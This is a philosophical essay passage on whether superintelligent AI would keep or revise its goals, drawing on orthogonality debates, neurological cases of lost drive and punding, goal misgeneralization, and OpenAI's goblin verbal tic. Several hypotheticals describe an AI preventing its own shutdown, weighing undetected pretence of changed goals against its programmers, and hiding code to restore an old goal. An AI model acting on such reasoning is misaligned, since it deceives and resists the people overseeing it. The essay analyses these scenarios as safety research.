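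It is hard to see how a superintelligence with only instrumental intelligence would become dangerous. An ordinary chess program has no information about the world beyond the board. To threaten anyone, it would have to realise that people and power stations affect its chances of winning. Müller and Cannon see no reason why a program that could think this broadly couldn't also ask whether winning at chess matters. They question the idea of a hugely improved Go program that can work out that it won't win if somebody turns it off, but can't consider that some things are more important than Go.

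Häggström replies that the program could entertain both thoughts. A superintelligence can consider any claim that we can, but it won't necessarily accept it. Greater intelligence would make it less likely to conclude that the moon is green cheese, for example. Suppose the program considers the claim that killing everyone would be bad, other things being equal. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the program will correctly conclude that the claim is false. If "bad" means "breaks the Ten Commandments", it may well agree, but keeping them is not one of its goals.

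This also explains why one thought could change the program's behaviour when the other didn't. The program would win fewer games if somebody turned it off, so it has a reason to prevent this. The thought that some things are more important than Go gives it no reason to act differently unless it already cares about being guided by what is important.

Müller and Cannon mention four reasons reflection might not improve a superintelligence's behaviour. The system might be unable to reflect on its goals, or choose not to. It might reflect but never revise them, or revise them but not act on the new ones. They object that people do sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. Häggström agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goals and sometimes would, and that it would act on whatever goals it ended up with. But he thinks it would rarely revise its final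 goals, because it would judge any new goal by the one it already had.

Dung similarly replies that a superintelligence could probably reconsider its goal, but that this ability doesn't give it a motive to change the goal. A contented vegetarian could perhaps train himself to enjoy steak, but being able to do so gives him no reason to try.

Müller and Cannon had already discussed the suggestion that an AI might see that it should pursue other goals but lack the motivation to do so, and they ask whether such insight without motivation is possible. Dung's professor makes it easier to believe that it is, at least if insight means theoretical understanding. Müller and Cannon also ask whether a superintelligence with no motivation at all would be dangerous. The sand counter, however, is strongly motivated to count.

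Müller and Cannon have a better case against people who think that a planner with wide interests must overlook questions about its own goal. An AI that could predict how islanders, governments and journalists would react to its plans would almost certainly notice that people find its goal absurd. Häggström and Dung can accept this, but their arguments must then rely on what the AI would do with that thought, rather than on any narrowness in its thinking. Müller and Cannon admit that they may be wrong, and that an AI with only instrumental intelligence could still cause very significant damage.

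The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a superintelligent paperclip maker couldn't rise above its narrow goal, see that preserving ecosystems was better, and switch. Häggström answered that a machine that did this would have had the goal of making paperclips until something worthier came along, rather than simply making paperclips. He admits that this answer is somewhat circular, since it assumes that a superintelligence could have a stable final goal of making paperclips, which it couldn't if the Moral Realism Tall Order is true.

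### Why an agent would keep its goal

Häggström's view that a superintelligence would rarely revise its goal depends on goal preservation. If someone urged the sand counter to cure malaria instead, it would compare how many grains it could expect to count under each goal, and keep its current one. Malaria would affect the decision only if it slowed the count, for example by making workers sick.

The sand counter compares the two goals by the standard of its present goal, which favours the present goal from the start. But it has no other standard to use, because its goal hasn't changed yet.

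In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the necessary means to the goals it has, but not to preserve those goals. Once an agent has abandoned a goal, the requirement no longer applies to that goal. For example, a woman who has given up her ambition to climb Everest isn't being irrational when she sells her boots.

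An agent could have a moral reason to keep its goals. For example, a pacifist might refuse a drug that would make him want to kill, because he believes killing is wrong. But Southan and colleagues point out that the instrumental convergence thesis doesn't assume moral realism, so an argument for goal preservation within that thesis can't assume it either.

They may be right that an agent can drop a goal without being irrational, but this doesn't tell us much about what the sand counter would do. The sand counter still has its goal when it decides whether to drop it. If it always chooses whatever it expects will get the most grains counted, it will choose to keep the goal, whether or not rationality requires this. The timing problem matters more for an agent that has goals but doesn't test every decision against them. Such an agent might lose interest in sand without having made a mistake.

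Even an agent that does test every decision might sometimes choose to change its goal. Bostrom lists four kinds of exception:

- **Social signalling.** An agent may want others to see what its goals are, so that they will trust it to keep its side of a bargain.
- **Social preferences.** Other agents may care about its goals, so it may change them to please or to frustrate these agents.
- **Preferences about its own goals.** An agent may have a final goal of becoming compassionate, for example.
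- **Storage costs.** If the sand counter's goal included elaborate rules for counting sand on Mars, and it was very unlikely to get there, it might delete them to free up memory.

Häggström gives an extreme example in which another agent has preferences about the paperclip maker's goal. A more powerful AI captures the paperclip maker, reads its code, and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the paperclip maker refuses, its captor will destroy it and every paperclip it comes across. If it obeys, its captor will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The paperclip maker calculates that obeying will lead to more paperclips, so it replaces its goal with preserving ecosystems.

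Häggström notes that this wouldn't work on every agent. Some theorists have proposed decision rules that would make an agent refuse this kind of blackmail, partly so that nobody would have a reason to attempt it.

### An agent that changes its goal to win trust

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a hypothetical paperclip-making AI that changes its own goal. When it reaches human-level intelligence, it realises that its programmers will probably turn it off because its interests conflict with theirs. It considers promising to look after them, but it can see that it would break the promise once it no longer had anything to fear, and that the programmers can probably see this too. It therefore rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to making paperclips and to what the programmers want.

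Some invented numbers show how this could be a good decision for an agent that wants only paperclips:

| Choice | Chance that it stays on | Paperclips if it stays on | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the goal openly | 0.1 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Really change the goal | 0.9 | 400 | 360 |
| Pretend to change it, undetected | 0.9 | 1,000 | 900 |

The changed agent makes fewer paperclips because it spends much of its time on the programmers' wishes, but it is so much more likely to survive that the change still serves its original goal. Pretending to change would serve that goal even better if it worked. If the programmers could see through the pretence, the agent would be no better off than if it had openly kept its goal, so its best choice would be to change.

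Miller and colleagues say that an agent will usually change its utility function only if it expects the change to produce better results by its old utility function, it cares how other agents will treat it, and those agents can at least partly observe its utility function.

The paperclip maker in the story later extends its concern to the rest of humanity, because anyone it left out would be right to fear it. It also makes its code easier to read so that people can check that it has changed. It no longer wants to turn everyone into paperclips by the time it becomes powerful enough to do so.

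The changed agent now cares about people, but it worries that it might again want to make only paperclips. Its earlier self would have liked to gain the programmers' trust and then go back to making only paperclips, so it might have hidden a program in the code to restore the old goal. The agent uses considerable computing power to look for this program.

Changing one's goal to please others can also go badly wrong. Miller and colleagues imagine that a paperclip maker and a thumbtack maker form an alliance, and each adopts the goal of making both. A third AI then threatens them with war unless they adopt its own goal, which is to make thumbtacks and rid the universe of paperclips. They agree because they now both care about thumbtacks, and peace would let them make so many more. Each change seemed worthwhile to the paperclip maker at the time, but it ends up hating paperclips. It could have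 prevented this by making its first change in a way that ruled out any later change that was bad for paperclips.

Whether the trust-seeking paperclip maker refutes the orthogonality thesis depends on which version is meant. Miller and colleagues distinguish a strong version from a weak one, though they use these terms differently from Yudkowsky. The strong version is that more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any final goal in every environment. The weak version is that for more or less any such combination, there is some environment where it is possible.

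Their story counters only the strong version. A highly intelligent agent that wants only paperclips may not keep that goal for long among powerful neighbours who can read its code. But an agent far more powerful than any other needn't worry about what the others think, and Miller and colleagues accept that it could have more or less any goal. Bostrom claims only that such combinations of intelligence and goals are possible in principle, so his thesis seems to survive.

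Miller and colleagues also consider a case in which many equally advanced AI systems compete to survive. Other things being equal, an AI that devotes 51% of its concern to staying loyal to its friends is a better ally than one that devotes 50%. Each AI could therefore gain a slight advantage by giving up a little more of its original goal, unless they all agreed to stop. They think the survivors might end up with nearly the same utility function and only a trace of their original goals.

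When an agent changes its goals as part of a bargain, greater intelligence does affect those goals, because a more intelligent agent understands bargaining better. But a paperclip maker that comes to care about people this way does so to secure the bargain, not because it discovers that they matter. It would have been just as willing to adopt a love of cruelty if its programmers had wanted that and could verify the change.

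### Many goals, some of them vague

People don't usually adopt new goals as a means to their old ones. In Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, Scrooge comes to care less about money and more about other people's company, but not because he expects generosity to make him richer. Readers think he has become a better man. If people can change in this way, a superintelligence might be able to as well.

Dung's first answer is that people's final goals may be basic biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. Scrooge would then have found only a better way to satisfy drives he always had. This seems too simple, since a hunger striker can put a political cause above her need for food, even if she can't stop feeling hungry. Dung's second answer is that many AI systems may get their final goals from a training process that is independent of their reasoning, which may not be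 true of people.

A further difference is that people have several goals, and often don't know exactly what they are. Müller and Cannon observe that we often reflect on a goal when it conflicts with another and we have to decide which is more important. Bostrom suggests that people are often happy to let their goals drift because they don't know them precisely. Häggström thinks this uncertainty is why some of us try one aim in life after another until we find something that suits us. His example of a human being as single-minded as the paperclip maker is a drug addict who robs his mother to pay for his next dose.

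The sand counter example may be unrealistic in giving the AI one clear goal, which leaves it with no conflicts between goals and nothing to find out about what it wants. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues that even the goal of making paperclips is far too vague for programmers to specify completely. They would have to decide whether to count staples, paperclips 20 nanometres long, and paperclips so flimsy that they would snap as soon as anyone used them. If an object counts as a paperclip only when someone might use it to hold paper, a paperclip maker would have to leave some paper and some people in the world.

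Petersen concludes that an AI with a complex goal would have to work out for itself what the goal was. Petersen suggests it could do this by looking for the version that fits best with everything else it believes and wants. For example, it would have to drop a goal that both required and prohibited very small paperclips. This kind of reasoning seems impossible at first, because any standard the AI used to choose between versions would be its real goal, and without a standard its choice would be arbitrary. But consistency can guide the AI's reasoning without being a further goal like making paperclips.

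Wanting to preserve its goal helps such an AI less than it helps the sand counter, because that desire doesn't settle whether staples count. As the AI works through such questions, its reasoning could change what it pursues, even if it never decides to replace its goal.

An AI with conflicting goals would have a reason for reflection that the original sand counter lacked. Suppose it wants both to help the people of Boracay and to count the island's sand, and the islanders ask it to stop digging up the beach. It could make its goals more consistent by deciding that the islanders matter more than the count. But it could also do so by persuading itself that the islanders really need an accurate count, and then keep digging.

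Petersen is more optimistic. He thinks any superintelligence would have certain beliefs that, together with this search for consistency, would be enough to make it behave ethically. He acknowledges that whether consistency alone would be enough is highly controversial. The philosopher Allan Gibbard has suggested that a Caligula who wanted to maximise suffering could be perfectly consistent.

Häggström, using a suggestion from Armstrong, describes an AI's final goal as moving through a space of possible goals as the AI revises it. If the orthogonality thesis is right, the goal could settle almost anywhere in that space. If the Moral Realism Tall Order is true, the goal will always end up at the one morality prescribes. There could also be a moderate number of settling places, each attracting goals that start nearby. Developers would then have to find out which places were good and give the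 AI a goal that started close enough to a good one. The AI on Boracay might end up devoted to the islanders or to the sand, depending on how much it cared about each when it began to reflect.

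## Intellect and motivation in people

Nobody can study the sand counter, so arguments about whether it would give up its goal rely heavily on intuition. People are the only minds with general intelligence that researchers have been able to examine closely. Some patients have lost almost all their drive but kept most of their intellect, while others have started spending hours a day on pointless tasks. Evidence also suggests that a good intellect helps people little without suitable motives.

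### Losing drive

People with auto-activation deficit start almost nothing on their own, but respond when prompted. The condition usually follows damage to both sides of the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help turn motives into action. *Pure psychic akinesia with bilateral lesions of basal ganglia* (Laplane, Baulac and colleagues, 1984) describes three such patients with normal intellectual capacities. According to Laplane (2001), patients tend to stay in a chair or in bed all day and ask nothing, although they answer questions appropriately.

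*Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* (Habib, 2004) describes a 60-year-old university professor who used to start work at three in the morning and loved gardening, reading and fine food. Small strokes damaged his basal ganglia, and within a few weeks he had lost interest in all of it. His memory remained intact and his intellect strong. But at appointments he would sit silently until his neurologist asked the first question, answer it well, and then explain that he had been thinking of nothing. In more than seven years of follow-up, he never started the conversation, and he never seemed depressed, anxious or bored.

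Habib also recounts the case of a 19-year-old woman in Corsica with the same condition. Her parents left her on a bench in the village square one morning to rest, and found her in the same place after sunset. Another time, she lay on a beach while the shade of her umbrella moved away from her, and she was badly sunburnt. She presumably knew that the sun burns skin, but this didn't make her move.

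The professor's intellect did have one gap. He did very badly on a card-sorting test in which people have to discover the sorting rule by trial and error, and he hadn't found the first rule after 50 attempts. His reasoning may have been at fault, or he may have stopped coming up with ideas to try.

Patients who partly recover provide clearer evidence. Habib reports that a 58-year-old travelling salesman had trouble with memory and abstract reasoning after two small strokes. These problems disappeared over a year, but his drive didn't return. *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* (Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues, 2019) describes nearly the reverse in LD, a 26-year-old kitchen aide whose heart had stopped after a heroin overdose. Between 15 and 36 months afterwards, his ratings for loss of drive and emotional indifference improved by about 75%, and by the end he was choosing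 films and going shopping without prompting. He still had great difficulty with planning, and he scored 13 on a word-recall test where a typical score is about 39.

Drive and intellect should have recovered together if they were a single capacity. But Riveros and colleagues note that very few patients have shown such a clear separation, and that people with this loss of drive often have trouble planning too. A person who can't work out what to do next may also look unmotivated. Levy and Dubois treat this as a separate form of apathy in *Apathy and the functional anatomy of the prefrontal cortex-basal ganglia circuits*.

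The professor shows that someone can keep a great deal of knowledge after losing nearly all interest in using it. His case isn't evidence that a brilliant mind can have a petty goal, since he had hardly any goals left. He told his doctors, "I do things just because I ought to, without any liking or enthusiasm." Hume's critics could cite him as a man who acted on his beliefs about what he ought to do when his desires no longer moved him. Hume's followers could reply that he must have kept a faint desire to do his duty. His sense of duty led him to do little. He occasionally taught, as a routine, and he went to board meetings but never spoke on his own initiative.

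### Taking up something petty

A few patients with auto-activation deficit do develop an odd pursuit. One of Laplane's patients felt an "absolute necessity" to count until reaching a multiple of nine. Similar pointless activity is more common among people who take drugs for Parkinson's disease. The disease destroys brain cells that produce dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in movement and motivation, and the drugs replace or imitate dopamine. *Punding Behavior as a Red Flag for Dementia* describes a 65-year-old man on such a drug who spent huge amounts of time adding up tables of numbers for no obvious reason.

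Doctors call this behaviour punding. Patients may collect or sort objects, or take them apart and put them back together, neglecting sleep and family life. *Neuropsychological aspects of impulse control disorders in Parkinson’s disease* (Scanferla and Djamshidian, 2026) gives estimates that 1.4% to 14% of people with Parkinson's do this, with the highest figure among patients on larger doses. According to the paper, patients often find the activity unrewarding, yet become anxious or annoyed when interrupted.

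In Seoul, Yoo, Yun and colleagues (2015), in *Patterns of Neuropsychological Profile and Cortical Thinning in Parkinson’s Disease with Punding*, found 10 punders among 186 patients. For eight of them, the activity was closely related to an old job or hobby:

| Occupation | Activity | Hours spent (presumably per day) |
|---|---|---|
| Farm worker | Sorting farming tools | 3 |
| Music professor | Playing the piano | 4 |
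| Insurance salesman | Checking email | 5 |
| Housewife | Setting her house in order | 8 |

In seven of the ten, punding began within six months of an increase in medication. The farm worker is unlikely to have discovered a new reason to value tidy tools shortly after his dose went up.

Yoo and colleagues gave the punders a series of mental tests and compared them with 43 patients who didn't pund. The two groups did about equally well on attention, language and memory. The punders did significantly worse on only one test, averaging 64 against the other group's 83. It involved naming the ink colour of words that spelled out different colours. With only ten punders, the study could easily have missed other differences. Brain scans also suggested that the punders had thinner tissue in parts of the frontal lobes, which help people hold back unwanted actions. The punders may therefore have lost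 some of their ability to stop, as well as gained a desire to continue.

Doctors define punding as behaviour without a goal, and it looks more like Dung's habitual control than the pursuit of a trivial goal. The farm worker who went back to his tools whenever someone interrupted him might seem to have such a goal by Dung's standard, but he wasn't using everything he knew to sort as many tools as possible, whereas the sand counter uses its whole intellect to count.

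Some other patients do use their intelligence to serve a new motive. Scanferla and Djamshidian describe people who become addicted to their Parkinson's medication. They press their doctors for higher doses, hoard pills and find extra supplies, often while the drugs are causing severe involuntary movements. This takes planning. The new motives can also differ morally. One man was arrested for maiming and killing dozens of cats after he started a dopamine drug, and he stopped when he came off it. Other patients have become so generous that they endangered their own finances. A drug acting on a vulnerable brain changed these patients' motives, and no argument was needed to change them.

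### Wanting without liking

Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, who study addiction, think we are often wrong to assume that people who keep pursuing something must enjoy it. In *Liking, Wanting and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction* (2016), they say that the brain circuits that make us want a reward are separable from those that determine how much we like it.

Robinson and Berridge (2024) explain how they came to this view in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*. In the 1980s, they and most of their colleagues thought dopamine produced pleasure. To test this, Berridge and others destroyed 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant parts of rats' brains. The rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord. But when the researchers put a sweet solution into their mouths, the rats licked their lips as much as normal rats did. Stimulating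 the dopamine system made rats pursue food more without seeming to like it more.

A rat's facial expression is indirect evidence of pleasure, but studies of people provide similar evidence. Parkinson's patients with depleted dopamine rated milkshakes as normally pleasant, even when they were too apathetic to seek them out. In another experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very small dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said both buttons gave only a placebo and often insisted they had tried them equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more.

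Robinson and Berridge use this distinction to explain addiction. They think that repeated drug use makes some people's dopamine systems over-responsive, so that reminders of the drug produce an increasingly strong urge to take it, even if the person enjoys it less than before. Other researchers think that people with addictions mainly take drugs to escape withdrawal and other distress. Robinson and Berridge agree that this is one motive, but point out that people often relapse months after their withdrawal symptoms end.

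Whichever theory is right, a person can know that a drug is ruining her life, sincerely wish to stop, and still feel a powerful urge to take it. This counts against the idea that a mind will stop wanting something once it knows better. But her knowledge is also part of the reason she wants to quit. Many people who abuse drugs in their twenties stop on their own by their thirties or forties. The sand counter has no second desire, like her wish to quit, that its knowledge could support.

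### Clever people with different morals

These patients might show only what can happen when something goes wrong in a brain. Armstrong's examples are people whose brains were, for the most part, working normally. He notes that great scientists and mathematicians have had very different politics and morals. Robert Oppenheimer was left-wing and John von Neumann right-wing. Armstrong calls Darwin very humanitarian and Newton vindictive. Few scientists have had the chance to do something truly evil, but he names some who did, including Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's biological warfare experiments on prisoners, and Ted Kaczynski, a mathematician who killed people with letter bombs.

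Armstrong also points to the enormous range of things people have wanted. His examples include saints, serial killers, foot fetishists, conceptual artists and "instinctive accountants". He suggests looking through a biographical dictionary of famous people, but adds that it would understate the range because it includes only people whose societies let them become famous.

The range looks narrower if we consider everything these people wanted, not just what made them unusual. Newton and Darwin both wanted food, sleep and the good opinion of at least some other people. The saint and the serial killer probably did too. As far as we know, none of them cared about only one thing. Armstrong's examples are good evidence that intelligence doesn't determine a person's morals, but they don't show that every set of goals is possible for an intelligent person.

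In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains why he doesn't fully share the fears of people such as Yudkowsky. An online essay, *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, quotes his objection to what he calls the practical version of the orthogonality thesis. If we accept it, he says, we can't regard education and knowledge as ways of making people morally better. He thinks they often do, and supports this by claiming that few great scientists backed Nazism.

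Werner Heisenberg, a founder of quantum mechanics, is an ambiguous case. He never joined the Nazi party, and an SS newspaper attacked him for defending modern physics, but he stayed in Germany and worked on its wartime nuclear research. Armstrong's list includes two clearer exceptions, the mathematician Oswald Teichmüller and the Nobel Prize-winning physicist Philipp Lenard, both committed Nazis.

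A few exceptions can't refute a claim about what most great scientists did. But to judge whether ability made a difference, we would need to know how many Germans of similar background but ordinary ability backed the Nazis. The Nazis also persecuted Jewish scientists, who had an obvious reason to oppose them whatever their insight into ethics. Even if the pattern is real, education does more than increase knowledge. Schools also reward cooperation and bring children together with people unlike themselves, and most children already care about others to some extent.

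Armstrong and Aaronson could both be right. Lenard's case is enough to show that a brilliant physicist can be a Nazi, while Aaronson's claim is about how often this happens.

### Where intellect seems to need motives

In 1985, Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a patient called EVR in *Severe Disturbance of Higher Cognition after Bilateral Frontal Lobe Ablation*. He was a successful accountant until he was 35, when surgeons removed a tumour and some of the surrounding tissue from the front of his brain. He still scored well above average on intelligence tests, and unlike Habib's professor, he did well at card sorting. But he went into business with a man he had been warned about, and went bankrupt. He lost a series of jobs and divorced twice. He could spend hours choosing a restaurant, comparing the menus, seating and atmosphere and driving to each place to see how busy it was, and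 still be unable to decide.

EVR still knew how people ought to behave. When Jeffrey Saver and Damasio tested him on imaginary social problems, he could suggest solutions, foresee their consequences and reason about moral dilemmas at least as well as healthy people. He had trouble only when he had to decide for himself in real life.

Damasio thinks that feelings normally mark some options as good or bad before we have considered them in detail, and that EVR had lost this help. If so, competent action requires caring about the options in some way as well as knowing about them. The operation may instead have damaged an intellectual ability that standard tests don't measure, such as learning from serious mistakes. Then EVR's intellect would have been less intact than his scores suggested.

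On Damasio's explanation, a person needs motives to make decisions, but those motives don't have to be admirable. A miser who cared only about price would have chosen a restaurant in minutes. EVR's case therefore makes it harder to believe that a highly competent mind could care about nothing, but it isn't evidence against one that cares only about something trivial, such as sand.

According to Dung, the philosopher Peter Railton suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations depend on each other. This would count against a gap between capability and motivation. In support, Railton cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths, people who show little remorse or concern for others. If he is right, a highly intelligent AI might respond to moral considerations by default, and developers couldn't easily remove this tendency without seriously damaging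 its other abilities. Railton doesn't claim that every possible superintelligence would be moral.

Dung again replies that recognising moral considerations is different from caring about them, and he suggests that psychopaths might be real amoralists. Both sides can therefore cite psychopaths as evidence. To decide between them, we would have to know whether psychopaths' learning deficits help cause their lack of concern or the two merely tend to occur together.

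The cases of brain-damaged patients don't settle this either, because Railton's hypothesis is about how abilities develop. EVR and the professor became good at their work while their motives were normal. A retired ballet dancer may keep her technique long after she stops caring about ballet, but that doesn't show she would have learned it without caring.

### From people to machines

The brain's anatomy partly explains why drive and intellect can be impaired to different degrees in people. Riveros and colleagues think that the upper parts of the basal ganglia mostly serve thinking and the lower parts motivation, so an injury may affect one more than the other. An artificial neural network might have no such division, or a quite different one. Brain injury is also a poor guide to what an undamaged network would be like.

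The evidence that intellect needs motives may not carry over to machines either. EVR perhaps needed feelings to narrow down his options because people can't compare every restaurant in detail. A planner also needs a way to rank its options, but the expected number of grains would be enough. People usually study for years only if they are curious, ambitious or afraid of failing an exam, while a language model might acquire its knowledge in pretraining without any such motive. But it learns from text by people whose knowledge and motives developed together, which may make some combinations of the two more likely than others.

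A language model that does nothing until someone types a question resembles the professor only superficially. He was awake and had nothing on his mind, while the model is idle because no one is running it. Developers can also put a model in a program that keeps prompting it to take the next step, and it may then work for hours. This shows that it can act without a person's constant encouragement, but doesn't show whether it wants anything.

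Armstrong's argument from human motives comes closest to applying directly to machines. He says that if a person has ever had a certain goal, and we can build AI with human-level abilities, we could probably build one with that goal. This would follow if we could make a working digital copy of the person's brain. Armstrong then imagines copying a charity worker who is obsessed with saving lives in distant countries, and replacing "saving lives" with "maximising the number of paperclips" in the copy. He admits that this step is more speculative. The charity worker's concern for strangers may be connected to much else in her mind, such as her memories of being helped, and nobody knows whether she would be as good at her work if she lost that concern.

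## How training gives capable models odd preferences

AI developers can keep records of how they trained a model, and these sometimes reveal where an unexpected leaning came from, whereas nobody could trace every experience that made the charity worker care about strangers. In one well-documented case of a very small leaning, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins more and more often from late 2025, and the company explained why in April 2026.

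### Knowledge from one process, leanings from another

A language model gets most of its knowledge in pretraining, but it can pick up preferences in post-training, when a reward signal scores its answers and an algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. In the simplest setup, the score covers the whole answer and the algorithm has no information about which words earned it. It therefore makes everything in a high-scoring answer slightly more likely, including phrases that had nothing to do with the score. Most of these effects cancel out because the same phrases also appear in low-scoring answers, but a phrase that appears slightly more often in high-scoring answers will gradually become more common.

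Suppose a model uses a metaphor about a creature, such as a goblin, in one answer in 1,000, and each round of training raises the odds of such a metaphor by 5%. After 60 rounds, the odds are 1.05⁶⁰ ≈ 19 times as high, and about one answer in 55 contains one. The model needn't have learned or forgotten anything about goblins. It could still explain that they don't exist and that a question about income tax doesn't require mentioning them.

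Evolution seems to have given people some of their preferences in a similar way. Ancestors who liked sweet food ate more ripe fruit, which gave them energy and helped them survive and have children. People still like sweetness even when it doesn't serve this function. A dieter may enjoy a drink whose sweetener contains no energy, and she isn't confused about nutrition, since she bought the drink because it was low in calories.

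Langosco, Koch and colleagues also draw this comparison in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Evolution selects for genetic fitness, but people tend to care more about food and love than about how many descendants they have. Food and love are proxies, things that usually accompanied the real objective during learning. Langosco and colleagues expect a learner to settle on a proxy if it is simpler than the objective or brings rewards more often. Eating, for example, brings rewards several times a day, while having grandchildren takes decades.

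The comparison with evolution has limits. Developers, unlike evolution, have intentions for what they make, and they can test a model and retrain it. Evolution also shapes genes, which build a brain that then learns for itself, while training adjusts the connections in a network directly. And a language model learns from human writing, so it may copy human preferences that it would never have developed on its own. In the dialogue on If Anyone Builds It, one of the birds thinks making a machine would be so unlike evolution that she is less hopeful it would produce love or friendship. She may be right, but if the two processes are so different, we can't infer much from our taste for sugar about which odd preferences a machine will have.

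### Where the goblins came from

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins to GPT-5.1, though it may have started earlier. After the model launched in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Both words could still be rare after increases of that size, and OpenAI wasn't especially alarmed.

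The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and both users and employees noticed it. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) lists some of the phrases that users reported, such as "because ovens are filthy little goblins". OpenAI investigated again and found that the goblins clustered in one part of ChatGPT. Users could choose a personality for the model, and one of the options, called Nerdy, came with instructions to be an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". We can work out how much more often the word appeared per response with Nerdy than without it:

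(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 78

The instructions might account for some of this, since a playful mentor could well be fond of goblins. But mentions had grown from one model to the next, and OpenAI suspected that something in training was amplifying them. It compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward signal OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the outputs with those words higher, doing so in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

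Nobody at OpenAI had decided to reward goblins. The audit doesn't quite prove that the reward signal favoured the words themselves, because answers that mentioned goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and the signal was meant to favour playfulness. Either way, training would have made mentions of goblins more common.

The Nerdy reward already favoured goblins during training, whereas the preference for sweetness worked well until the world changed. OpenAI was more like a dog breeder who keeps the friendliest puppies from every litter without noticing that most have white paws.

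### How the habit spread

OpenAI had applied the reward only when the model was following the Nerdy instructions, but the model also mentioned goblins without them. OpenAI tracked these mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the instructions. If the share of answers mentioning a goblin doubled from 4% to 8% with the instructions, for example, it might have doubled from 0.05% to 0.1% without them. An increase that small would be easy to miss, but ChatGPT gives so many answers without the Nerdy instructions that even a tiny share of them would include many mentions of goblins.

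OpenAI thinks that reusing the model's outputs in training then made goblins more frequent. The reward encouraged a playful style, and some of the playful outputs contained goblins, so the model began to mention them more often. Some of its outputs became examples for a later stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate the examples it receives. This made the model more likely to mention goblins, which could put still more of them into the next set of examples. When OpenAI searched the examples it had used for GPT-5.5, it found many containing "goblin" or "gremlin". Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also appeared unusually often, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

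Once a habit appears in the training examples, a model can learn it without the reward that started it. The public version of GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tried to find out why some habits spread and others don't. They trained copies of two small open models to show one of four behaviours, such as mentioning goblins or praising the user. Each copy saw one of 15 standing instructions throughout its training, which made 120 trained models in all. They then tested each copy under the other instructions.

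Zhao and colleagues also measured, before any of the training, how far each instruction moved the model's internal activity from its usual state. The further an instruction moved it, the more a habit learned under that instruction tended to stay confined to it rather than spread. The correlation was 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other. They suggest that a model has a default character that influences all the others it plays, so anything it learns as the default character carries over to them.

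OpenAI's goblins don't quite fit this explanation, because the company rewarded them in a character, Nerdy, that had its own style. Zhao and colleagues trained a model under a similar-sounding instruction, Playful Mentor, and the habit of mentioning goblins mostly stayed there. Goblins appeared about 62 percentage points more often under that instruction than under the others. Such a large gap is still compatible with what OpenAI saw, because a habit can be far rarer outside its original setting and still grow there at the same relative rate. In another experiment, they first trained a model to mention goblins with no special instruction, then gave it more goblin training under particular instructions. This reduced the gap from 63.5 points to 4.8. Reusing goblin-filled outputs as general training examples could have had a similar effect on OpenAI's models.

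To curb the habit, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal that favoured creatures, and filtered examples containing creature words out of its training data. These measures came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. Employees testing the model in Codex, the company's coding tool, noticed the goblins at once. OpenAI added a standing instruction never to talk about goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant to the user's question. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces the instruction.

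### A goal or a verbal habit

By Armstrong's informal test, an agent has a goal if it achieves similar outcomes from very different starting positions. The goblins turned up in very different places. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI's 'goblin' problem*, people who used GPT-5.5 to run agents on their computers found that it kept calling software bugs "gremlins" and "goblins". When OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki asked the model to draw a unicorn out of text characters, the result looked much more like a goblin, according to The Decoder. The drawing is weak evidence, however, because it is hard to draw a unicorn with text characters.

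A capable system that was trying to mention goblins would have gone much further. It could have put one in every sentence or steered unrelated conversations towards folklore, but OpenAI doesn't report anything like that. Dung's version of the test also requires a system to keep up the state it aims for when something disturbs it, and OpenAI doesn't mention any attempt by GPT-5.5 to evade the instruction in Codex.

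A woman who says "basically" in every other sentence isn't trying to make the word more common. She doesn't choose friends who give her more chances to say it, and she won't be upset if an editor cuts it from her article. The goblins look much more like this habit than like the sand counter's counting. In *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) define a verbal tic as a recurrent expression or pattern that is "only weakly tied to local communicative need". They add that frequency alone isn't enough, because technical writing often has to repeat its terms. The goblins fit this definition, but the frogs don't.

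Dung's distinction between habitual and goal-directed control suggests the same answer. Training had taught the model to use a creature when a playful reply had room for a metaphor. The model preferred goblins in the sense that it was more likely to choose one when another image would have worked as well. But nothing suggests that it planned anything for the sake of goblins, so this is evidence about how a trivial final goal might begin, not a case of a capable AI that has one.

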